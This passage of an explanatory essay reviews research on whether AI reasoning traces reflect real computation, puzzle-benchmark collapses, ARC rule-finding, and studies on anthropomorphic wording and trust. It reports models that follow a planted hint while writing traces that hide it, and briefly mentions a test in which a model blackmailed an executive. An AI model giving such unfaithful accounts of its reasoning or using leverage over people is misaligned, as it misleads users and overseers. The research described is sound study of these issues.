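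People also take longer over easy problems of an unfamiliar kind, so trace length arguably measures how hard a problem is for the model. But a user can't tell from the length alone whether the model is working through a difficult problem or is lost on an easy one.

The evidence from R1 is similarly ambiguous. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that on several problems from the AIME competition, accuracy rose with the length of the trace up to a point and then fell. In multiplication, R1 was always right with numbers of up to six digits and almost always wrong with numbers of more than twelve digits, however much it wrote. Some cognitive scientists have reported that reasoning models use more tokens on problems that take people more effort. Others have replied that this correlation doesn't show that people and models solve the problems in a similar way.

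### Computation behind a row of dots

Replacing the working with a row of dots did not help Google's model in 2022, but in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) at New York University found a task where dots do help. They trained a very small model to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero when each column of digits is added separately and only the last digit of each sum counts. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the answer is yes, because the first digits of 10, 73 and 27 add up to 10 and so do the second digits, which leaves a zero in both columns.

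On lists of twelve three-digit entries, the model got 66% right when it had to answer at once, which was close to guessing, and 100% right with a row of dots before the answer. The dots carry no information, so the model must have done the extra work in its internal states while it processed them. The researchers confirmed this by reading the answer from those states after different numbers of dots, and found that accuracy rose as the number of dots increased.

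The model did not learn this easily. Half of its training examples had to show the sum of every pair, where no sum depends on another. When the researchers trained it on dots alone, it did no better than when it answered at once. Training it on written steps that each depended on the last also failed in nearly every run. Dots did not help commercial models of the time on ordinary tests, but *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that they help some recent large models. On two-step questions about the positions of letters, dots raised the accuracy of DeepSeek's V3 model from 61% to 70%. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as one would expect if the model uses filler to work on the question.

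So a trace can leave out work that the model did. But there is a limit to how much it can leave out, and this is one of the better replies to the position paper. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of operations in sequence before it produces the next token. Dots let it do more operations in parallel, but not a longer sequence of them. Writing down an intermediate result, such as the 3 in the cafeteria problem, does allow a longer sequence. Pfau and colleagues summarise mathematical work on which problems this affects. One example is working out the combined effect of a long series of shuffles, as when someone follows a ball under cups that a magician keeps swapping. If the series is long enough, a model that can write only dots cannot solve the problem in general, but a model that writes down where the ball is after each swap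 can.

When a model does solve such a problem, its trace must contain some of the intermediate results, so it can't be as empty as a row of dots. But people still may not be able to read it. The model might record the ball's position in a code of its own, or surround it with sentences that have nothing to do with how it got the answer.

### Planting a hint

Researchers call a trace faithful to the degree that it states the factors that actually produced the answer. Since nobody knows all of those factors, a common test is to add one deliberately. Suppose we ask a model which of these numbers is prime: (A) 51, (B) 57, (C) 59 or (D) 87. It correctly answers C. We then ask again, with a note that a professor thinks the answer is B, and it answers B. If it keeps answering C without the note and B with it, we know the note changed the answer.

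We can now read the second trace. If the model wrote that it was following the professor, the trace is faithful in this respect. If it wrote a paragraph arguing that 57 has no divisors, and never mentioned the professor, it is not, and the paragraph must also be wrong because 57 is 3 × 19. Over many questions, the score is

faithfulness = traces that mention the hint ÷ answers that the hint changed

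If the hint changes 50 answers and the model mentions it in 15 of those traces, the score is 30%.

Anthropic ran tests of this type on reasoning models in 2025 and published the results as *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites that paper among several studies in which models relied on hints without acknowledging them. Kambhampati and colleagues think people's surprise at the Anthropic result shows how widely they assume that a trace explains the answer.

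The hint test gives clear evidence that a trace can leave out something that decided the answer, but weaker evidence about how often this happens in ordinary use. A model can copy a professor's answer without writing anything down, because copying takes almost no computation, but it may be unable to do a long calculation without writing. So we can't judge from a low score on hints how well a trace describes the solution to a hard problem. A high score wouldn't settle that either, because a model that always mentions the professor may still leave out other influences that nobody tested.

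### Which steps change the answer

Zhao and colleagues, at Northeastern University and Berkeley, looked at ordinary mathematics problems with no hints and tested the steps of a trace one at a time. They changed the numbers in a step slightly, stopped the model there, and asked for its final answer. If the step matters, the model should become less confident in the answer it would otherwise have given. They did this once with the earlier steps intact, to see whether the model needed the step, and once with the earlier numbers altered as well, to see whether the step could lead to the answer without their support. The score is the average of the two effects:

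score = ½ (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose that altering a step lowers the model's confidence from 90% to 86% in the first case and from 40% to 30% in the second. The step's score is the average of the two drops, ½ (0.04 + 0.10) = 0.07. Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if its score is 0.005 or less, which means that altering it changes the model's confidence by an average of at most half a percentage point. On a standard set of mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps were decorative in Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% in Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% in Nemotron3-Super-120B. These are recent models with up to about a trillion parameters, so the objection that small models are unrepresentative doesn't apply.

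Some of the decorative steps were checks. A check can be real even if it leaves the answer unchanged, as when a person checks a sum and finds it correct. Zhao and colleagues could tell real checks from empty ones because they had put errors in the earlier steps for a check to catch. In one of their examples, the check in the trace gave the right result, but the model still answered with the wrong number. In another, the model used the result of the check and answered correctly.

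The method may count too many steps as decorative. It asks for the answer immediately after each step, so a step that matters only because later steps build on it could get a low score. This might partly explain why later steps scored higher on average. Zhao and colleagues partly addressed this by also removing steps and giving the shortened traces back to the model. The model kept most of its accuracy without the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but its accuracy fell quickly when they removed the highest-scoring ones.

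That last result also counts against any claim that traces are only for show. Other researchers, including Bogdan and colleagues in *Thought Anchors* (2025), have looked inside models for the steps that matter, and the position paper explicitly exempts this kind of work. Zhao and colleagues did some of it too. They measured how a model's internal state at high-scoring steps differs from its state at low-scoring ones, then added that difference to the model's state at a step it had been ignoring. This could make the model use the step, and sometimes it then corrected an earlier error. So whether a model uses what it has written depends at least partly on something in its internal state that researchers can find and change.

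Kambhampati and colleagues say there is only circumstantial evidence that traces correspond to internal computation. The evidence is now better for some steps, since changing them changes the answer. But their advice to users still holds, because a trace mixes steps that matter with steps that don't, and the two look alike. Zhao and colleagues needed access to the model and many repeated runs to tell them apart, which someone reading a trace in a chat window does not have.

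### What an unfaithful trace leaves open

A model with an unfaithful trace may still have reasoned. The small model trained on swapped traces wrote out a search of the wrong maze every time, yet it then found a correct path through more than 80% of new mazes of a familiar kind, so the path did not come from the written search. The model that wrote only dots was also computing something that depended on the numbers in the list. If reasoning means reaching a conclusion through steps that support it, those steps may have taken place inside the network, where the trace doesn't show them.

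The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people's explanations of their own judgments are often a poor guide to the mental processes behind them. Someone can solve a problem by reasoning and still give a poor account of how she did it. A model's trace differs from such an account because the model writes it before the answer and can use it to reach the answer, but the trace may still be a poor guide to how the model got there.

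A sensible-looking trace doesn't prove reasoning either. If the professor had happened to be right, the model that followed him could have written a flawless explanation, and no reader would have known that the answer came from him. To find out whether the model can recognise a prime number, we would have to give it other numbers without telling it what anyone thinks.

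## What do the models' successes and failures show about reasoning?

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which became a well-known case against the idea that reasoning models reason. They tested models on puzzles instead of the usual mathematics problems, which the models may have seen in training. The researchers could make the puzzles larger without changing the rules, and they used a simulator to check every move.

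### Four puzzles and a collapse

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. She may move only one disk at a time and may not put a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap ends of a row. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless her own is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

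Shojaee and colleagues ran 25 attempts at each puzzle size. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without a trace, and DeepSeek's R1 with V3, which doesn't write one. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. On the smallest puzzles, the models without a trace did as well or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, which varied by model and puzzle, every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. Near that size, the reasoning models started writing shorter traces, although they had plenty of tokens left. For two of the puzzles, the researchers also tried giving the models the solution method in the prompt, but it didn't help.

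The researchers concluded that these models had not developed a general ability to solve planning problems, and that current methods may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

### Long answers and impossible puzzles

To move n disks, you move the n − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, move the largest, and then move the smaller ones on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1, so M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and 15 take 32,767.

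*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by the model Claude Opus, objected that some answers were too long to fit within Apple's limit of 64,000 tokens. Lawsen estimated 10 tokens per move. The table shows the length of each answer and the chance of a perfect list if a model gets each move right 99% or 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Perfect list at 99% per move | Perfect list at 99.9% per move |
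|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | under 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | almost 0 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

So 12 disks fit within the limit and 13 do not, and Apple's revised paper leaves out everything above 12. But the limit can't explain the main result, because the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggests that the models cut their answers short, as one did "to avoid making this too long". An answer cut short would be an incomplete list of correct moves. Shojaee and colleagues instead found mistakes, typically around move 40 of the 255 needed for eight disks.

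Small error rates explain more. A person who understood the method perfectly but got one move in a hundred wrong would usually solve the puzzle with five disks and almost never with ten. A sudden collapse is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the method. River Crossing is harder to explain this way. With three pairs it takes only 11 moves, so a model that got each move right 99% of the time would solve it about 90% of the time, yet Claude failed it. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few of the larger River Crossing puzzles because they are rare on the web.

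The River Crossing test also mistakenly included puzzles with no solution. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three, but the original study counted models' failures on these puzzles against them. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a replication, confirmed the error. The revised Apple paper drops those puzzles and notes that most models were already failing at three pairs.

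Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy, though from few trials. Apple's researchers reply that such programs are standard and probably in the training data. They compare the test to letting a student use software in an exam on integration. The program shows that the model can produce a method that works for any number of disks, even if it memorized that method. But the models also failed when they were given the method, so at least part of their difficulty was in carrying it out. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose laboratory had similar results, told Quanta Magazine that he wants a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not people call that reasoning.

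### Newer models and Bubeck's claim

Later tests found the same pattern in newer models. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a rerun of the Tower of Hanoi in which no answer hit the token limit, so answer length was not the main problem. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 was tested on 21 logic puzzles and solved none of the five hardest examples on at least nine of them. On Mosaic, it solved four out of five at normal difficulty, using about 21,900 tokens each, but none at the hardest level, using about 8,900. On Keen, it wrote almost three times as much at the hardest level and still failed.

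Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles and again reported a collapse (*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*). They argue that a model that really reasoned would get worse gradually, so an abrupt drop suggests pattern matching. But their formula for the chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi raises the chance of a correct move to the power of the number of moves, so it predicts a sharp drop for anyone who ever makes mistakes.

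Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that the Apple results were "wrong". He blamed a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. Nobody appears to have published a test of that claim. The studies above all used models older than GPT-5.5, so they can't show whether he is right. A test would be easy to run, since the puzzles and the rules for checking answers are public.

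### Right answers from unintended rules

A model can also succeed on a test without showing the ability the test was meant to measure. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles published by the AI researcher François Chollet in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A simpler set, ConceptARC, groups such puzzles by ideas like "inside and outside". GPT-4 solved only 25% of the ConceptARC puzzles, according to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023).

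In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave the 480 puzzles to newer models. OpenAI's o3 got 77% right when the grids were written as numbers, compared with 73% for people, who saw pictures. The researchers also asked for the rule behind each answer. About 27% of o3's correct answers came with a wrong rule or one the designers had not intended, compared with about 7% of people's. The 7% figure is less certain because the researchers couldn't classify about a fifth of people's rules.

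In one puzzle, which used arbitrary numbers as labels for colours, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to take the colours that appear least often and choose the one with the second-lowest number. Both rules give 5 for a row of 3, 5, 8, but for 5, 3, 8 the intended answer is 3 and Claude's rule still gives 5. A person looking at the picture would not think of ordering the colours by number.

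The rule a model states may not be the one it used. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule matched the model's grid in over 90% of the cases they examined. A match is useful evidence when the answer is wrong, but when two rules give the same correct grid, it doesn't show which one the model used. They avoided this problem in a simpler experiment by replacing the ten digits with symbols such as "&" and "@", which leaves every puzzle logically the same. GPT-5.2's score on the original ARC puzzles fell from about 79% to about 65%, so the model relied partly on the familiar digits but still solved most of the puzzles without them.

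When the models saw pictures instead of numbers, their scores dropped sharply. On the pictures, o3 with programming tools got 29% right but stated the intended rule for 40%, so its score underestimated how often it had found the rule.

In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) then tested each rule in five ways. A model had to write the rule as a program, recognise correct examples, invent a new example, repair a broken one, and work backwards from a result. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84–89% of the original puzzles in the usual format. But the five models in the study passed all five tests on only 21–58% of those puzzles, and on 1–8% of 50 new ones.

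Some of that drop is expected from combining the tests, because a model with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests would pass all five only 59% of the time. People took no comparable set of five tests, so we don't know how far their scores would fall. Models also often contradicted a rule that they had already written correctly as a program, which is more telling than the drop.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) reports similar inconsistency in models whose parameters are public. The best of them, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one of ten examples for 93% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23%. It averaged 63% per example, so if its successes had been spread at random, it would have got all ten right on only about 1% of puzzles. It had evidently found a reliable rule for some puzzles but not for others. After the model had read the examples, its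 internal states also tended to be similar for puzzles that needed the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, even when the puzzles looked different. This suggests some real abstraction, although the researchers haven't shown that the model uses it to find the answer.

### Success in mathematics

Soon after the Apple study appeared, reasoning models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis acknowledged how hard this is, writing that even very successful mathematicians may list such a medal on their CVs all their lives. Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to rediscover or improve solutions to 67 problems. Then, in May 2026, the OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

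Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% when Tier 4 came out in July 2025. In September 2026 the outlet QbitAI reported, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and replaced the original 50 Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43. But these changes can't account for much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer, a model that scored 5% would have solved only about 9% of the rest.

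A model can't solve an open problem by recalling the solution, because none exists yet. Subbarao Kambhampati, who led the position paper against calling traces "thinking", thinks reasoning models instead do "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. In his view, they stitch together steps like those in their training data into a plausible result that someone can then check. This might describe how a model found a proof, but mathematicians also build proofs from known techniques. If the steps of a new proof support its conclusion and the model had to find and combine them, it did much of what the functional account of reasoning requires, even if it found each step by its resemblance to an old one.

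A correct proof is also better evidence of reasoning than a correct grid. Someone can be right about the colour in the middle for a bad reason, but a proof sets out its reasons, and mathematicians can check them without knowing how the author came up with them. A correct proof doesn't show whether the model would solve the next problem, or how many failed attempts went unpublished.

Melanie Mitchell, who worked on the Santa Fe studies, worries about models being "right for the wrong reasons". She told Quanta Magazine that people want models to have the right reasons so that they can trust the answers, including those that are hard to check. If Claude had used its colour rule on a long series of rows that happened to be in numerical order, it would have been right every time until the first row that was out of order. A checker can catch such a mistake in mathematics, but someone who asks a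 model whether to take a job abroad has no checker. The model's good record on other questions should reassure her only if the method behind it also works for her question.

### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's test, replaces the fixed grids with interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of them, but the best AI score when the test was released in March 2026 was 0.5%. In September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with standard software that works with any company's model, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its input.

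The model was the same, so the 37 points came from the software. But neither score measures the model alone, because even the standard version uses a scaffold to pass information back and forth. How much credit the model deserves depends on what the software adds. A program that keeps useful notes in view is like a notebook, and we usually still credit a person who uses a notebook with reasoning. A program that worked out the rules of the environment would be doing the reasoning itself. Managing the input seems closer to keeping a notebook, though deciding what to keep can be a large part of solving a problem.

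The Tower of Hanoi raises the same question. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system built on language models that can solve the puzzle with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Apple's researchers would say that outside help hides what a model can do by itself, which is reasonable if the question is about the model. A company that wants to know whether a product will work should test the whole system. To measure how much the model and the software each contribute, researchers could swap in a weaker model, then restore the original and remove parts of the software.

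### From "it doesn't reason" to "it can't"

People who deny that models reason sometimes conclude that models will never do a certain task. They argue that the task requires reasoning and that models don't reason. This argument works only if "reasoning" means the same thing in both premises.

If "reasoning" means conscious thought, or thinking as people do, the second premise may be true, but the first is doubtful. According to Quanta Magazine, it was hard to imagine in the 1990s that brute-force search could beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Champions use judgment to choose a few promising moves, but a computer beat Kasparov by searching through enormous numbers of them. If "reasoning" means reaching a conclusion through steps that support it, the first premise is more plausible, at least for new proofs. But the second needs evidence about the particular task, because a model's failure at River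 Crossing isn't evidence that it can't reason about geometry.

Shojaee and colleagues warned that their puzzles covered only a narrow slice of reasoning, and they didn't predict that models would fail at the olympiad. But a reader who concluded from the phrase "the illusion of thinking" that models would be useless for serious mathematics would have been wrong within a year.

Claims about permanent limits can also be wrong because they assume a fixed error rate. Lawsen notes that other researchers had presented the build-up of small errors as a fundamental limit on language models. If each step is right 99% of the time, the chance of a perfect run falls to one half after about 69 steps. At 99.9% it takes about 690 steps, and at 99.99% about 6,900. An improvement that barely changes a model's score on single steps can therefore let it complete tasks ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing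 Returns* (2025) reports that on one simple task, GPT-5 carried out 2,176 steps in a single turn and Claude 4 Sonnet carried out 432.

The evidence also counts against the opposite inference, that a model that reasons can do whatever a reasoning person can. Without programming tools, o3 beat people on ConceptARC puzzles written as numbers but solved only 6% of the same puzzles shown as pictures. A solver that reasoned through the number versions as people do should have found the pictures easy.

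How a model was trained is a better guide to what it will do than either verdict on whether it reasons. According to Kambhampati, models have improved steadily in programming and mathematics because developers can automatically reward right answers. That gives much less reason to expect the same progress on questions where nobody can check the answer.

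## Do these words change what people believe about AI?

Critics of "reasoning" and "thinking" usually assume that the words change what people believe about AI. Whether they do may depend on how people come across the idea that a model thinks. Some read a description, such as a news article about a model that "thinks through" problems. Others use a chatbot and see a trace, or a summary of one, beside its answer. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the language people use to describe a system from the human-like features its makers build into it. A trace written in the first person is a built-in feature, and it may affect users who never read an article about AI.

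### The same articles in two wordings

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether descriptions of AI change what people believe about it. Between January and May 2026, the researchers recruited 900 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They excluded anyone who had a computing degree or had taken an AI course. Participants answered a survey before and after reading three articles, which totaled seven or eight pages. The researchers also excluded people who answered fewer than seven of nine reading questions correctly, which left 815.

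The researchers started from published articles, three about language models and three about recommendation systems, which suggest films on Netflix or products on Amazon. They wrote two versions of each. In the human-like version, they used verbs we associate with people and presented the AI as the one acting. In the plainer version, they replaced those verbs or presented the AI as a tool that people use. For example, one article says that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", which the plainer version changes to "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group read unedited articles about the dangers of AI, one of which describes a test in which a model blackmailed an executive.

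The surveys covered five topics: who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people may lose control of AI, whether AI will match or replace human experts, how far testing can make AI safe, and whether AI is good or bad for society. The researchers took 13 measures from the surveys. The table shows how much each group's average answer changed on three of these measures, each on a five-point scale.

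| What the group read | People | AI is good for society | Testing can make AI safe | People may lose control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 175 | +0.13 | +0.18 | −0.29 |
| Language models, plainer wording | 162 | +0.13 | +0.27 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 191 | +0.10 | +0.16 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plainer wording | 190 | +0.05 | +0.13 | −0.69 |
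| Warnings of danger | 97 | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.14 |

The wording made little or no difference, while the warnings lowered people's opinion of AI's effect on society and their confidence in testing. So people's views could change in one sitting. Hou and colleagues compared the warned group only with its own earlier answers. But the other groups took the same surveys and became slightly more positive, so the surveys probably didn't cause the drop.

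The last column is harder to interpret because the second survey asked about more extreme possibilities, such as people being unable to turn an AI off, and every group agreed less with those. We can still compare the groups, since they all answered the same questions. Agreement fell by about 0.7 points among people who had read about recommendation systems, but only by 0.3 or 0.4 among those who had read about language models. The subject of the articles seems to have mattered more than whether they described the AI as "thinking".

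### How strong the evidence of no effect is

An ordinary significance test can fail to find an effect, but it can't provide evidence that there is none. Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses:

Bayes factor = P(data | wording has no effect) ÷ P(data | wording has an effect)

For AI's effect on society, with both technologies combined, the factor was 8.21, so people's answers were about eight times as probable if the wording had no effect as if it had one. Someone who first thought the two equally likely should end up about 89% sure that there is no effect (8.21 ÷ (8.21 + 1) = 0.89). The researchers treat a factor above 3 as moderate evidence and one above 10 as strong. In the combined data, 12 of the 13 measures gave moderate evidence of no effect. The other, on whether AI will match human teachers within 10 to 20 years,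 was inconclusive.

To calculate how probable the data would be if the wording had an effect, the researchers had to specify how large that effect might be. They assumed it would typically be around half a point or less on a five-point scale, in either direction. The factor of 8.21 is good evidence against an effect of half a point but much weaker evidence against a tiny one. For the language-model articles alone, the factor was 6.64, and it fell to 3.43 when the researchers halved the effect size they expected. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that the wording probably changed the combined average by no more than an eighth of a point, about a third of the warnings' effect.

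The results for language models alone are less clear. Only seven of the 13 measures favoured no effect, and the fear of losing control, the measure closest to the critics' concern, was not among them. People who read the human-like version were slightly more worried than those who read the plainer one, as critics would predict, but a factor of 1.94 doesn't strongly favour either hypothesis. For recommendation systems, those who read the human-like version were slightly less worried.

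Inie and colleagues also list the worry that people who see a system as an independent agent will find it harder to say who is responsible when it fails. Hou and colleagues asked participants to rank the user, the developer and the AI system by how responsible each was for a series of mishaps, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. Human-like wording did not lead people to blame the system more, with a combined factor of 7.32 in favour of no effect.

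They also had people describe a picture of a chatbot conversation before and after reading, to see whether readers would adopt the articles' language. There was strong evidence that the wording of the language-model articles made no difference. People who read the warnings used more human-like language afterwards. The researchers call this strong evidence too, but the factor was only 2.7, which is inconclusive by their own rule.

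We can't learn much from the study about the word "reasoning". One of the language-model articles was OpenAI's announcement of an early version of o1. The plainer version described models with "a more in-depth computational process" instead of models that "spend more time thinking", but it still contained "reasoning" three times. Both groups also answered a reading question about what was new in o1, and the correct answer was evidently that it introduced "an in-depth reasoning process". So everyone who read about language models saw the word at least four times. Nearly 89% of the participants had also used a chatbot before, and a few pages of different wording may have little effect on people who have been hearing about AI for years.

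### Trust in products, and the name "AI"

Two years earlier, Inie and colleagues had tested whether human-like descriptions make people trust a product more. They invented eight pairs of products, such as two drones or two tutoring apps, and wrote two short descriptions of each product, one in human terms and one not. The 954 participants chose between the products in each pair, with one product described in each way. When asked which they would trust for themselves, people chose the product with the human-like description 2,544 times and the other 2,441 times. This difference, 51% to 49%, could be due to chance.

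People seem to have liked human-like descriptions of recommendation systems and personal assistants whichever verbs the study used, which may be why verbs of cognition at first looked like an exception. In the first round, only these products were described with cognitive verbs such as "know", "believe" and "decide", and people chose those versions 56.5% of the time. In the second round, the researchers used the cognitive verbs for tutoring and shopping apps instead, and the preference disappeared, at 49.8%. The recommendation systems and assistants now had verbs of action, such as "monitor" and "choose", and people still chose their human-like versions 55% of the time.

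Emily Bender co-wrote this study, and she and Nanna Inie later wrote the essay that applies McDermott's warning to "reasoning". Their essay doesn't depend on a link between wording and trust, but many critics claim there is one, and two of the leading critics looked for it and didn't find it. However, the test measured which of two imaginary products people preferred, not how much they trusted either, and some participants said they were choosing the lesser of two evils. Nobody used the products or relied on them.

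The name for the whole technology may matter more than the verbs used to describe what it does. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, examined whether such terms affect how people see systems that make decisions by algorithm. Bender and Inie mention research in which people associated "artificial intelligence" with greater competence than "machine learning", "decision support systems" or "sophisticated statistical models". Neither of the experiments on wording could have detected such an effect, because Hou and colleagues' plainer articles still described language models as a type of artificial intelligence, and one of Inie and colleagues' drones was called AI Scan Guards whichever description people saw.

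### How often people read such words

How much these words affect the public also depends on how often people see them. Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune of Iowa State University, with two colleagues, searched a database of over 20 billion words of news from 20 countries for "AI" or "ChatGPT" paired with mental verbs such as "learns", "knows" and "understands". *Iowa State University researchers dive into language that humanizes AI systems* (Draisey, 2026) reports that they expected to find such pairs everywhere, but found them less often than earlier research and opinion pieces had suggested. Many of the pairs they did find didn't describe AI as human-like in context. For example, writing that AI "needs" more electricity doesn't imply that it wants anything.

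Shardlow, Williams and colleagues used a different count, which gives a very different impression. In *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*, they examined a year of news articles and of abstracts from a leading conference on language technology, and found at least some human-like description of AI in 88% of the articles and 74% of the abstracts.

The two results are compatible, because language that describes AI in human terms can be rare among sentences and still appear in nearly every article. Suppose one sentence in twenty uses such language and an article has forty sentences. The chance that the article contains at least one such sentence is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. Shardlow and colleagues also counted other kinds of human-like language besides mental verbs.

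Neither count measures how often people read that a model reasons or thinks. A search for verbs that go with "AI" or "ChatGPT" would miss the phrase "reasoning model", a sentence like "o1 thinks before it answers", and the word "Thinking" on a chatbot's screen. The Iowa State researchers did not study social media, where there are no editors or style guides, and Aune said that some of her students call ChatGPT "he".

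### Seeing a trace beside the answer

The evidence about traces shown on screen comes from smaller studies. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited people who had finished high school and showed them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard engineering college entrance exam. Participants were meant to know enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged whether R1's answers to eight problems were right, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. Half of the answers were wrong.

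The researchers divided participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only R1's answer. The other four also saw, respectively, R1's full trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, and arguments on both sides. Another model wrote the arguments after R1 had answered, so they could not be a record of how R1 reached its answer.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
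|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept more answers, right or wrong. Their figures show that traces are persuasive, but not that they are uninformative. People who saw a trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, but accepted wrong answers equally often, so a smaller share of the answers they accepted were wrong. People who saw a summary, as most users of commercial models do, accepted slightly more right answers and slightly fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. Only the one-sided argument made people accept wrong answers more often,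 by about four points.

Each percentage in the first two columns rests on about 100 judgments by 25 people, so chance could easily produce a difference of ten points. The rise from 60% to 75% for right answers is suggestive but not certain. The study is also too small to rule out that a trace makes people accept noticeably more wrong answers, or noticeably fewer. These figures are therefore not enough to support the position paper from Kambhampati's group, which says that readers trust wrong answers more when they see a trace.

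How people rated the traces offers some evidence for the worry. After each problem, participants said whether the trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When they said it had, they accepted 87% of the answers, and only 56% of those were right. When they said it hadn't, they accepted 36%. A trace that readers find clear may therefore make them overconfident. But people who already believed an answer may have rated its trace more generously. The researchers can't rule this out, because they could not randomly assign people to find a trace helpful. Palod and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Kim and others, in which explanations from language models made people rely more on both right and wrong answers to general-knowledge questions.

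Other features of a trace may make people more cautious. Some participants in the small study behind *ReTrace* (2025), a tool that turns traces into diagrams, said that repeated self-checks and hesitations made them doubt the model. Most of the others said these features increased their trust, which they linked to understanding the trace better. Readers evidently differ on whether a phrase like "wait, let me check" shows care or confusion.

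A short rationale may not even make a system look more intelligent. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) put an AI assistant into a Reddit page and showed half of their 270 participants a panel that explained its output. The panel did not reliably raise their opinion of its intelligence. Participants who saw the assistant as more like a person also tended to think that it had the user's interests at heart. But among people who thought it equally intelligent, those who saw it as more like a person did not reliably think it more able. These last two results are only correlational, but they suggest that someone may correctly judge what a system can do and still wrongly assume that it has their interests at heart. A single question about trust would not reveal that mistake.

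Human-like features can affect trust in other machines. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, a 2026 paper on machine translation, cites an experiment in which people trusted a self-driving car more when it had such features, and a study in which seeming human was one of the strongest predictors of whether people trusted a robot and complied with it. Both results concern features that people experience directly, so they don't show that reading the word "thinks" in an article has the same effect.

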